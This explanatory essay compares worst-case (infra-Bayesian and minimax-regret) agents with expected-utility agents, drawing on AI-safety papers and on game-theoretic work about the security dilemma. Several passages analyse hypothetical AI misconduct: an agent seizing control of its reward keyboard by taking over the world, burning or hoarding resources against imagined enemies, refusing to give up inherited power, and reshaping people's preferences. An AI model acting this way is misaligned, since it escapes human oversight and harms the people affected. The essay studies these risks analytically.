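The agent's actions can matter even when no limited resource is involved, contrary to what the commenter thought. The researcher compared two hypotheses about a coin whose tosses the agent has to predict. Neither involves a resource that anyone could use up. If Murphy must choose the coin's bias once, at the start, the agent can learn the bias from past tosses and will do well in the long run. If Murphy can choose a new bias before every toss, past tosses don't help the agent predict the next one.

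The researcher next considered hypotheses under which the agent is doomed. Suppose the agent gets the same payoff $c$ under hypothesis $k$ whatever it does. That hypothesis adds $\zeta_k c$ to the score of every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore ignore an all-powerful enemy and plan for the worlds in which its choices matter. An agent that took the worst case over all its hypotheses together could not do this, because every action would score $c$ if $c$ were the lowest possible payoff.

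The energy hypothesis doesn't cancel out in this way, because burning energy changes the payoff under it. Let $\zeta_0$ be the prior probability of the hostile hypothesis, under which things can go as badly as the available energy allows, and let $\zeta_1 = 1-\zeta_0$ be the probability that the world is normal. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. An agent that acts normally gets 1 in the normal world and 0 in the worst case of the hostile one. An agent that burns the energy gets $x_1$ in the normal world and at least $x_0$ in the hostile one. The two scores are

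$$\text{act normally: } \zeta_1 \qquad\qquad \text{burn: } \zeta_0 x_0 + \zeta_1 x_1$$

so the agent acts normally when

$$\zeta_1(1-x_1)\ \ge\ \zeta_0 x_0$$

The left side is how much the agent would lose by burning the resources in the normal world, multiplied by the probability of that world. The right side is how much loss burning them would prevent in the hostile world, multiplied by the probability of that world.

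If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are both 0.3, burning scores 0.3 for certain and acting normally scores $\zeta_1$, so the agent burns the energy only if it gives the hostile hypothesis a probability above 0.7. The researcher expected that a real agent would have more than two options, and would probably act normally at first and burn energy only if things started to go badly.

This reply depends entirely on the prior. An agent that took the worst case across both hypotheses would compare 0.3 for burning the energy with 0 for acting normally, and would burn it. It would do so even if burning left it with 0.01 in both worlds. But if we add the hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does, both options score 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to burn anything.

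### How much of the objection survives

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't destroy resources as a matter of course. But the reply is less reassuring than the figure of 0.7 suggests, because that figure depends on the two payoffs. In general, the agent burns the energy if

$$\zeta_0\ >\ \frac{1-x_1}{1-x_1+x_0}$$

| What burning is like | $x_0$ (hostile) | $x_1$ (normal) | Burns if the hostile hypothesis is more likely than |
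|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous in either world | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Costly, but far better than the worst case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Cheap, with a little protection | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9% |
| Trivial beside the worst case | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The commenter had the last row in mind. If 0 is a hell designed by a superintelligence and 1 is ordinary life, a cold and empty world might be very close to 1. The researcher recognised this and said the choice could depend on whether a world without the energy is closer to the worst case or the best.

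The commenter wondered whether this was just Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens an enormous harm and the agent pays because the harm outweighs the tiny chance that the threat is real. It is very similar. An expected-utility agent with the same payoffs and probabilities would satisfy the same inequality, so the problem is not peculiar to worst-case planning. The researcher made a similar comparison for an agent whose hypotheses each threaten doom unless it performs one particular sequence of actions. It would perform whichever sequence had the highest prior, just as AIXI would. (AIXI is a theoretical agent that averages over every environment a computer could simulate.)

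But the worst-case rule can lead an infra-Bayesian agent to destroy things over a vague suspicion that would not move an expected-utility agent, provided that the suspicion has enough weight in the prior. Suppose the hostile hypothesis says only that somebody might use the energy against the agent, with any probability from 0 to 1. An infra-Bayesian agent scores acting normally as 0 under this hypothesis, so if it thinks the hypothesis 80% likely, it burns the energy. An expected-utility agent might give the hypothesis the same 80% but estimate a 10% chance of attack if it is true. Acting normally is then worth 0.92 to it, compared with 0.3 for burning the energy.

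However, the agent must also judge the burning by its worst case, as the farmer did with the dam. The commenter's superintelligence is clever enough to turn the surroundings into a hell, so it could presumably stop a weaker agent from setting off entropy-bombs. If it could, $x_0$ would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to try. Burning helps only against an enemy strong enough to ruin everything but too weak or slow to protect its own energy supply. Retreating armies burn crops and bridges because they face such enemies, but a hidden superintelligence doesn't seem to be one.

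Burning resources is also rarely the best way to deny them to an enemy. An agent that uses the energy for its own projects keeps it from the enemy just as well and gets more out of the normal world. With a higher $x_1$, the agent would act even if the hostile hypothesis were less probable, so the case for acquiring resources is stronger than the case for burning them. Burning is better only if the agent doubts it could guard what it acquired.

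So the objection does not hold for infra-Bayesian agents in general. It does hold for an agent that has no prior over its hypotheses, and for one that can deny resources to others while losing little itself. The second case may be common, although it can also arise with agents that are not infra-Bayesian.

### An agent with no prior over its dangers

The theory doesn't settle which doubts belong in the prior and which belong inside a set, and recent work shows that much depends on this choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for simple problems in which the agent's actions do not change its situation. The agent's designers can combine hypotheses with a prior, or put them in one large set and have the agent plan for the worst case in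 that set. They call the second option a Knightian mixture, after the economist Frank Knight.

They tested the agent on a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 70% of the time, and the other pays 1 30% of the time. In some worlds, the better arm is a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The agent had a prior over which arm was better but none over whether there was a trap. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that start with different beliefs about the trap. Regret is how much less an agent earns on average than one that knows everything about its world.

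| Worlds with a trap | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, thinks a trap 99% likely | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, thinks a trap 1% likely | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, thinks a trap 1% likely | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with accurate beliefs when traps were common, and far better than one whose beliefs were badly wrong. When traps were rare, it avoided an arm that was nearly always safe and so earned less than half of what it could have.

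In this experiment the agent protected itself by avoiding the arm that might be trapped, but it had no way to remove the trap. The published figures imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that the trap went off on 1% of pulls. Suppose an agent knew which arm was better and could give up some of its earnings to disable any trap on it. The infra-Bayesian agent would give up as much as 40, because a safe arm would raise its guaranteed earnings from 30 to 70. A Bayesian agent that thought a trap 1% likely would give up only about 6.5. The doubt that makes the infra-Bayesian agent avoid the arm would therefore also make it give up much more than the Bayesian for control.

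Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a more theoretical work that Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend newcomers start with, covers when such agents can learn and how traps can prevent it. A trap here is any mistake from which the agent cannot recover. Burning energy is a trap if the world is normal, and failing to burn it may be a trap if the world is hostile. No plan avoids both, so an agent cannot find out by trial and error which world it is in and then do the right thing. Proofs that an agent will eventually learn to act well usually assume there are no traps, so they don't help with the entropy-bombs, and the agent has to rely on its prior.

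### Narrowing Murphy's room by learning

In another discussion of the theory, a commenter asked about an AI system that has to learn what people want. If the system treats human preferences as an unknown part of the world, Murphy will pick the most unfavourable preferences that the evidence allows. The commenter wondered whether the system would study people to narrow Murphy's choices, or decide that study is pointless because Murphy always picks the worst case and learning can only rule out better ones.

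Both can happen, as the farmer's problems show. When she must plant a single crop and has two conflicting forecasts, she can guarantee herself at most 35. If she could learn which forecast was right before planting, she would plant wheat after the wet one and expect 80, or sorghum after the dry one and expect 60. Her guarantee would rise to 60, so she would pay up to 25 for the answer. If she could divide her field, she could already guarantee 50 and would pay at most 10.

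In the dam case, learning is worth nothing to her. When she is unsure about both her neighbour and her own attempt to seize the dam, she hedges and gets 6. If she received the worst possible news, that her neighbour is as likely to interfere and her attempt as likely to fail as she had feared, she would still hedge and get 6.

Learning therefore raises the agent's guarantee only if bad news would change what the agent does and Murphy cannot keep changing the answer. The first condition is likely to hold for human preferences, because a system that serves one set of preferences well may serve another badly. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a second slot machine that did not meet the second condition. The chance of winning could change before every pull, between 30% and 70% on the first arm and between 40% and 80% on the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, and no run of wins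 on the first would make it switch.

Learning about people takes nothing from them, so it is a much less worrying way to limit Murphy than an entropy-bomb. But if human preferences are part of the world, the agent could also narrow the possibilities by influencing what people want. Simple, easily satisfied preferences would leave Murphy very few possibilities to choose from. Nothing in the worst-case rule makes the agent prefer studying people to changing them, so that preference would have to come from the payoffs its designers gave it.

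## Learning agents that assume the worst

An agent cannot safely learn which actions are disastrous by trying them, but it can ask someone who already knows. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a learning agent that plans for the worst case and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. They prove that this agent, if it is pessimistic enough, will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. This result supports the view that worst-case planners leave things alone, although much of the agent's restraint comes from how Cohen and Hutter choose the set of models it considers.

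### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent gives every model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number $\beta$. These models form the set $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$, and the agent looks for the plan $\pi$ that solves

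$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the plan's expected reward under model $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose four models remain, and the agent can keep to its routine or try something new.

| Model | Probability | Value of the routine | Value of something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 12% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
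| D | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

An expected-utility agent would try something new, which averages 0.82 compared with 0.59 for the routine. The pessimistic agent would do the same if $\beta$ were 0.8, because its set would contain only A and B, or if $\beta$ were 0.95, which adds C. At 0.98 the set also includes D, and the agent keeps to its routine. The agent uses its models' probabilities only to decide which models to include, so a model with a probability of 3% can determine what it does.

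The agent also keeps a list of models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were right. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter's first guarantee is about performance. They assume that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true behavior, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. Then, with probability 1, the agent's own plan is eventually worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent keeps deferring as long as the mentor might do much better, so it keeps seeing what the mentor's actions lead to, and its leading models come to make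 the same predictions about them. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The second guarantee is about events that have never happened. An event here is anything that a program could recognise from the agent's history and its latest action. Cohen and Hutter assume that the list contains every world-model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, including the true one, and that a program could recognise the event within similar limits. The probability that the agent ever causes the event without a precedent is then at most

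$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of one particular gloomy model. The mentor may still cause the event. The designers don't have to define the event, or even think of it, but they do need an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise.

### Why new actions look disastrous

The gloomy model makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, so good experience before the event cannot refute it. After the event, it predicts a reward of zero forever. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the gloomy model stays in the set, and any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a plan with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers.

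The farmer seized the dam when she knew that her attempt had a 20% chance of failing. If she reasoned like Cohen and Hutter's agent, her set of models would also include one in which seizing the dam ruins her, and the attempt would score 0 instead of 6.8. But if she had never grown the crop that needs no river water, another model would score that crop 0 as well. She would change nothing and accept 5.2. The agent avoids novelty rather than exposure, so it rejects untried hedges as well as untried ways of taking control.

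The extra models produce this restraint because they keep the agent unsure about any attempt to take control, at least the first time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent as a means to something else. This is roughly the reverse of what the power-seeking theorems suggest about expected-utility agents.

In an online post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives a more intuitive example. Human operators in Oxford reward an advanced agent by pressing keys on a computer. The agent may suspect that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or only on which keys somebody presses. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 under both hypotheses, while taking over the world to control the keyboard earns 1 if only the keys matter and 0.05 if the operators' satisfaction matters.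 An expected-utility agent would take over if it thought the keyboard hypothesis was more than about 79% likely. A pessimistic agent with a $\beta$ of 0.95 would keep working as long as it gave the satisfaction hypothesis a probability above 5%, because any model with a probability above $1-\beta$ must be in its set.

The general guarantee requires far more pessimism than this. If the gloomy model has a prior probability of one in a million, $\beta$ must be 0.99999999 to reduce the risk to 1%. A long apprenticeship helps because it raises the probability of both the true model and the gloomy one. If the apprenticeship left the true model at 50% and the gloomy one at a thousandth of that, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough. Cohen is unsure how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. Nobody can run the agent as defined, because the calculations are intractable for any rich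 set of models.

### Bad precedents, emergencies and missing models

Suppose the mentor has been seizing dams for years. Seizing a dam then has a precedent, the model that predicted ruin has proved wrong, and the guarantee no longer protects the neighbours. The performance guarantee makes this worse, because if the mentor earns high rewards by seizing dams, the agent must eventually earn as much, and seizing dams is the obvious way to do it. The agent would still show some restraint, because taking a whole town's water supply could be new. But giving a dam back might be new too, so a pessimistic agent that inherited power from its mentor could be as reluctant to give it up as another agent would be to seize it.

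An agent that assumes the worst may also fail to act in an emergency. Suppose a dam will burst at noon unless the agent opens a gate that nobody has ever opened. If its worst-case estimate is 0 for opening the gate and slightly higher for waiting, it waits. A commenter on Cohen's post remarked that such a conservative agent cannot be moved to extreme action even by extreme circumstances. The timing also favors waiting, because a pessimistic model can assign low reward to the untried action immediately but to delay only when the deadline arrives.

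At noon, waiting may also score 0, in which case the agent defers to the mentor, who decides whether to open the gate. Without a mentor, all the options would tie at zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer inaction. Deferral gives the agent a fallback, as the hedge did in the dam problem.

The guarantee also fails if the models that predict disaster are missing. Cohen and Hutter note that their proof works for any list in which adding a disaster to one model always gives another model on the list. A practical system that learns its models from data may not have this property. If all its models predict that seizing the dam would work, the agent seizes it, because even the worst case among them is a success.

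A more recent paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), obtains caution in another way. Plaut and colleagues point out that Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the situation the agent has already reached, so an agent that had made its situation hopeless would count as a success because the mentor could do no better from there. They instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each face the consequences of its own mistakes.

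Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones, rather than planning for the worst case over a set of models. It assumes that the mentor's choice in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. Its average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and no situation ever repeats exactly. This is a stronger result about reward, and it shows that safe learning doesn't require worst-case planning. However, the learning may be very slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows as the number of steps raised to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the guaranteed average shortfall, the agent needs 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. The shortfall is also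 measured against the mentor, so this approach is no safer if the mentor seizes dams.

### Robots that learn while something pushes them

Cohen suggests approximating the pessimistic agent with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. Engineers were already training agents against adversaries, mainly because controllers that work in a simulator often fail on real machines.

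In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to balance a pole, run, swim, hop or walk while a second learning program pushed them. This adversary gained whatever reward the robot lost, and the two took turns learning. For each task, they trained 50 controllers this way and compared them with controllers trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. Without pushes, the best adversarially trained controllers earned 7% more reward on the running task, 8% more on the walking task, and about the same on the other three. They also performed better when the robot's weight or the friction of the ground changed.

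The adversary learned sensible attacks, such as pushing a tilted pole further the way it was already leaning. The robots learned to keep moving well despite the pushes, much as a central bank that responds more strongly to shocks limits their effects without preventing them. The robots had no way to disable the adversary, and Pinto and colleagues measured only reward, so we can't tell from the experiment whether robots would have given up reward to stop the pushes.

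The adversary's strength must be set carefully, because an adversary with no strength leaves ordinary training unchanged and one with too much can always prevent success. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) explains that a robot that learns to lean against one adversary's force may also keep leaning when the force is gone and lose its balance, and a new adversary can exploit the habit by pushing from another direction. The paper's remedy is to train against several adversaries. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, so it pushes too hard and makes training unstable. Later methods either add stability constraints, which need extra tuning, or let the adversary alter only the robot's own actions, which is less suited to lasting outside forces.

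### Mazes with no way out

The problem is worse when the adversary designs the whole environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal in mazes built by another program. A program rewarded whenever the agent fails soon learns to wall off the goal. Google Research's *PAIRED*, an account of the same project, adds that such a maze gives the agent no opportunity to learn. Every plan then has the same score, as it does against an all-powerful Murphy.

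Dennis and colleagues replaced the worst case with the largest regret, measured against the best policy for the same environment. The agent's problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \big[\,U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the environment, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that environment, and $U$ is the reward. These invented scores illustrate the difference:

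| Environment | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Difficult maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Maze with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case adversary would choose the last environment, while a regret-maximizing one would choose the difficult maze, where the agent has the most to learn. Regret depends on the best possible score, which is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent and used its lead over the first as an estimate of regret. The maze-building program is rewarded only if the second agent succeeds where the first fails. As the first agent improves, the program has to build harder mazes that are still solvable.

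They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. The worst-case rule does not guarantee this.

Minimax regret is a decision rule in its own right, which Dennis and colleagues trace to the statistician Leonard Savage. It can also reverse the farmer's decision. In the version where she knows that seizing the dam fails 20% of the time, her regrets are:

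| | Neighbour interferes 10% of the time | Neighbour interferes 60% of the time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hedge | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Seize the dam | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

A farmer who plans for the worst case seizes the dam, but one who minimizes regret doesn't, because regret includes what she would lose by seizing it if the neighbour turned out to be harmless. Even a farmer who minimizes regret would seize the dam if the chance of interference lay between 40% and 90%, because she would then never regret seizing it.

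### Regret after 2025

Researchers have since used regret to influence which goal an agent learns, as well as how well it performs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and training will rarely penalise the mistake. They proved that a policy with this mistake can come within a small margin of the best average reward if mazes where the two goals conflict are rare enough. However, a policy within the same margin of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best reward in any mix of mazes. This proof assumes that the agent can see the whole maze.

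The experiments used three simple games and varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the right goal only once that share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The most advanced adversary made new levels by editing earlier ones. When it was also given the best possible score on each level, agents learned the right goal at every share tested in all three games.

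That knowledge is rarely available. When the same adversary estimated the best score from past attempts, it did worse than random levels in the most complex game, where agents collected keys and opened chests. High scores on the revealing levels were hard to reach by chance, so its estimates of how much better the agent could have done were too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that agents trained with the plain worst-case rule can learn the wrong goal if some levels allow only low rewards. Those levels set the worst-case score, so mistakes on other levels may not lower it.

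The underlying guarantee still holds. Its current form, given in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), is that if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, the agent can solve every solvable level. But *TRACED* (2025) explains that existing methods use substitutes for regret, such as how far an agent falls below the highest score yet seen on a level. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists regret as the best-grounded objective in theory, alongside more practical ones such as how much an agent could still learn from a level. Zero-sum designs are also still in use, as in *COvolve* (2026), where language models write both the agents' policies and the environments that challenge them.

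### Shutting out the opponent

These experiments measured how well agents performed but did not count their attempts to control their surroundings. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) counted such attempts in a setup where two policies took turns steering one simulated body. The Control policy earned reward when its observations were predictable, and the Explore policy earned reward when Control's observations were surprising.

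One environment had a dark room and a room full of randomly changing objects, with a door between them. Control steered the agent for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control again. Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore learned to go back to the other room and move as far from the door as possible, so that Control would not have time to return. Control then learned to lock the door during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out. Control's strategy combines withdrawal with control of the environment, because it retreats to a quiet place and also limits what its opponent can do.

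In a second test, which points the other way, Fickinger and colleagues added a switch that stopped lights from flashing and counted how often agents used it. An agent that minimized surprise without an opponent pressed the switch about as often as the agent with an opponent. The agent with an opponent pressed it more only when the experimenters reset its memory of past observations more often. So a preference for predictable surroundings was enough to make an agent control the lights, whereas locking the door made sense only because somebody might open it. The graphs use the best three of six runs for each method, so they are weak evidence of how reliably agents learn either behavior.

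Explore is more like the farmer's neighbour than like Murphy, because it acts inside the same world as Control and a locked door can stop it. Pinto's robots could learn to cope with the program that pushed them, but they couldn't switch it off. The agents in the mazes could also only learn to cope, because the program that built the mazes had finished before they went in.

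## Two states that cannot read each other's intentions

Unlike Murphy, a rival state has fears, and it may arm in response to a state that arms out of fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No higher authority enforces states' promises, so each state has to protect itself, and much of what it does to protect itself endangers others.

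A householder can usually avoid the dilemma by hedging. She can put bars on her windows, move to a safer district or keep away from dark streets, and only criminals have reason to object. States often have no such option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened other countries, whatever Britain intended, because it could also raid their coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies.

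Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that comes close to worst-case reasoning. Britain was considering building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built one too, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building, but never mentioned that both sides might refrain. Considering that possibility would not have changed a worst-case planner's choice, because the worst result of not building was still a Russian railway.

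### A stag hunt and a game of chicken

Jervis compares states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he trusts the others to stay. Likewise, states may all prefer peace but still attack because they fear being attacked.

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The best result for a driver is to keep going while the other gives way, and the worst is a crash. These are one state's payoffs in a version of each game:

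| Game | The state's choice | Rival stays peaceful | Rival attacks | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Peace | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Attack | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | Peace | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | Attack | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A state that follows the worst-case rule chooses attack in the stag hunt and peace in chicken. If both states follow it, each gets 1 in the stag hunt, where each could have had 4, and 3 in chicken.

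An expected-utility state keeps the peace in the stag hunt if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to attack, but the same belief leads it to attack in chicken. Pessimism about the rival makes war more likely in the stag hunt and less likely in chicken. As in the earlier examples, the set of models matters too. If a worst-case state could rule out any chance of attack above 40%, it would attack in chicken but choose peace in the stag hunt, where peace would guarantee it 2.4 and attacking 2.2.

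When a state rules out none of its rival's actions, the worst-case rule picks the option with less exposure in both games. In the stag hunt that option is attack, which yields between 1 and 3, while peace yields between 0 and 4. This counts against the view that worst-case agents mainly withdraw, because here a state depends less on its rival by attacking it. The attack is a form of control, but it protects the state as a hedge would.

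The rival may also know how the state makes decisions. In the stag hunt, a rival who expects an attack does best to attack as well, which is the outcome the state feared. In chicken, a rival who expects the state to choose peace can attack, taking 4 and leaving the state with 1, so a state that always plans for the worst is easy to bully. Jervis explains that this is why each player in chicken tries to convince the other that it will stand firm.

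Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the worst-case choice. If a peaceful state could survive a first blow well enough to get a payoff of 2, a state planning for the worst case would choose peace in the stag hunt. Jervis considers vulnerability to a first blow the strongest force behind the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong powers all around it and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Making war more terrible can have the same effect as reducing vulnerability. If a mutual attack were worth less than 0 in the stag hunt, the worst-case state would again choose peace.

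### Whether attack beats defence, and whether anyone can tell them apart

Jervis identifies two variables that determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack.

Adding forts to the stag hunt shows why the first matters. Suppose a state with forts gets 3 if its rival stays peaceful, because forts cost money, and 2 if the rival attacks. A state that plans for the worst case builds forts, and attacking would be no better, whatever it believed about its rival. But if attackers can easily overrun forts, so that a state with forts gets only 0.5 when attacked, the state that plans for the worst case attacks instead. The farmer seized the dam for the same reason when she had no crop that could grow without the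 river.

The second variable determines how the rival responds. A state cannot invade with forts, so a rival that sees only forts has no new reason to attack. Russia chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which would slow an army crossing the border in either direction. The purpose of most weapons is less clear. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its advancing troops, even though such missiles seem purely defensive. If the rival sees forces that could be used for attack or defence, it may decide that an attack is more likely than not, and then the stag hunt gives it a reason to strike first.

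Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell them apart | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states can often all be fairly secure |
| Others can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

He thinks that most periods of history have resembled the world in the top right. Europe before 1914 came closer to the top left, because its leaders wrongly thought that attack had a large advantage. Bismarck's wars had been short and decisive, and the leaders expected the next one to be similar. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had understood the weapons they already had, they would have been in the doubly stable world, and their armies could have rushed to their own trenches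 instead of the enemy's territory. He acknowledges that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

Nuclear weapons deter attack much as a strong defence does, because an attacker expects to be destroyed in return. Missiles on submarines are relatively easy to recognise as a deterrent because they are poorly suited to finding and destroying the other side's submarines. One side can therefore build more of these missiles without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

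### How a little suspicion spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, study how states might act if neither knows how willing the other is to fight. A state's payoffs are:

| | Rival attacks | Rival stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | $-c$ | $\mu-c$ |
| Stay peaceful | $-d$ | 0 |

Here $c$ is the state's own cost of attacking, $\mu$ is what it gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and $d$ is the harm it suffers if the rival attacks first. Baliga and Sjöström treat $\mu$ as a measure of greed and $d$ as a measure of fear, and they assume that $d$ is larger. Each state knows its own cost but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If $F$ is the chance that the rival attacks, an expected-utility state attacks when

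$$c < \mu + F\,(d-\mu)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 1, $d$ is 10 and the highest possible cost is 9. One state in nine has a cost below 1 and attacks whatever it expects its rival to do. But if one rival in nine will attack, attacking also makes sense for a state with a cost below 2. Two rivals in nine will then attack, so states with costs below 3 attack as well. This continues until every state attacks, although eight in nine would have stayed peaceful if they had been sure their rival would too.

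If costs could be as high as 18, the spiral would stop at a cost of 2, and only about 11% of states would attack. This is because many states would find attacking too costly even if they were certain their rival would attack.

None of these states follows the worst-case rule. A state that did, and could not rule out an attack, would compare $-c$ with $-d$ and attack whenever its cost was below 10. With costs of up to 18, about 56% of worst-case states would attack. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning is therefore enough to start a spiral of fear, but the worst-case rule can lead many more states to attack.

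In games like this one, actions are strategic complements, meaning that a state has more reason to attack if it expects its rival to attack. In chicken they are strategic substitutes, so the same expectation gives it less reason to attack. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) link complements to situations where whoever strikes first has an advantage. This can lead to a preemptive attack, which forestalls a strike thought imminent, whereas a preventive attack, like the one on Iraq in 2003, aims to stop a threat from growing. They link substitutes to disputes where a state makes an aggressive move, such as sending soldiers into contested territory, hoping the other side will back down. In the 1750s, France and Britain both sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to support their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither side could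 easily retreat.

Talking can stop the spiral even though talk is cheap and anyone can lie. Baliga and Sjöström let each leader announce "hawk" or "dove" before choosing what to do. If $\mu$ is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which states with moderately low costs say "hawk", while the most aggressive and the most peaceful both say "dove". The results are surprising:

- Two hawkish announcements lead to peace, because a state determined to attack would have said "dove".
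- One announcement of each kind leads to war.
- After two dovish announcements, peaceful states stay peaceful, and only the few most aggressive ones attack.

Talk works because the moderately aggressive states, through which fear would have spread, identify themselves. As $\mu$ approaches zero, peace becomes almost certain. But a dovish message would do little to reassure a state that plans for the worst case. The most aggressive rivals send the same message, so that state's lowest payoff from staying peaceful is still $-d$.

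### Ambiguity about other players

A rival's intentions are a source of ambiguity, and whether more ambiguity helps or harms the players should depend on the game. Reviewing earlier work, *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) reports that Eichberger and Kelsey concluded in 2002 that greater ambiguity about what others will do moves players towards results that are better for everyone in games with strategic substitutes, such as chicken, and towards worse results in games with strategic complements, such as the stag hunt.

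The experiments in the review give this some support. Kelsey and Le Roux found that ambiguity about other players had opposite effects in the two kinds of game, and that it affected people more in games than when they made decisions alone. In coordination games, players tended to avoid strategies with ambiguous results. But Ivanov used games to classify people by their attitude to ambiguity and found that most would not fit a model of worst-case planning: only 22% were averse to ambiguity, while 32% liked it and 46% were neutral.

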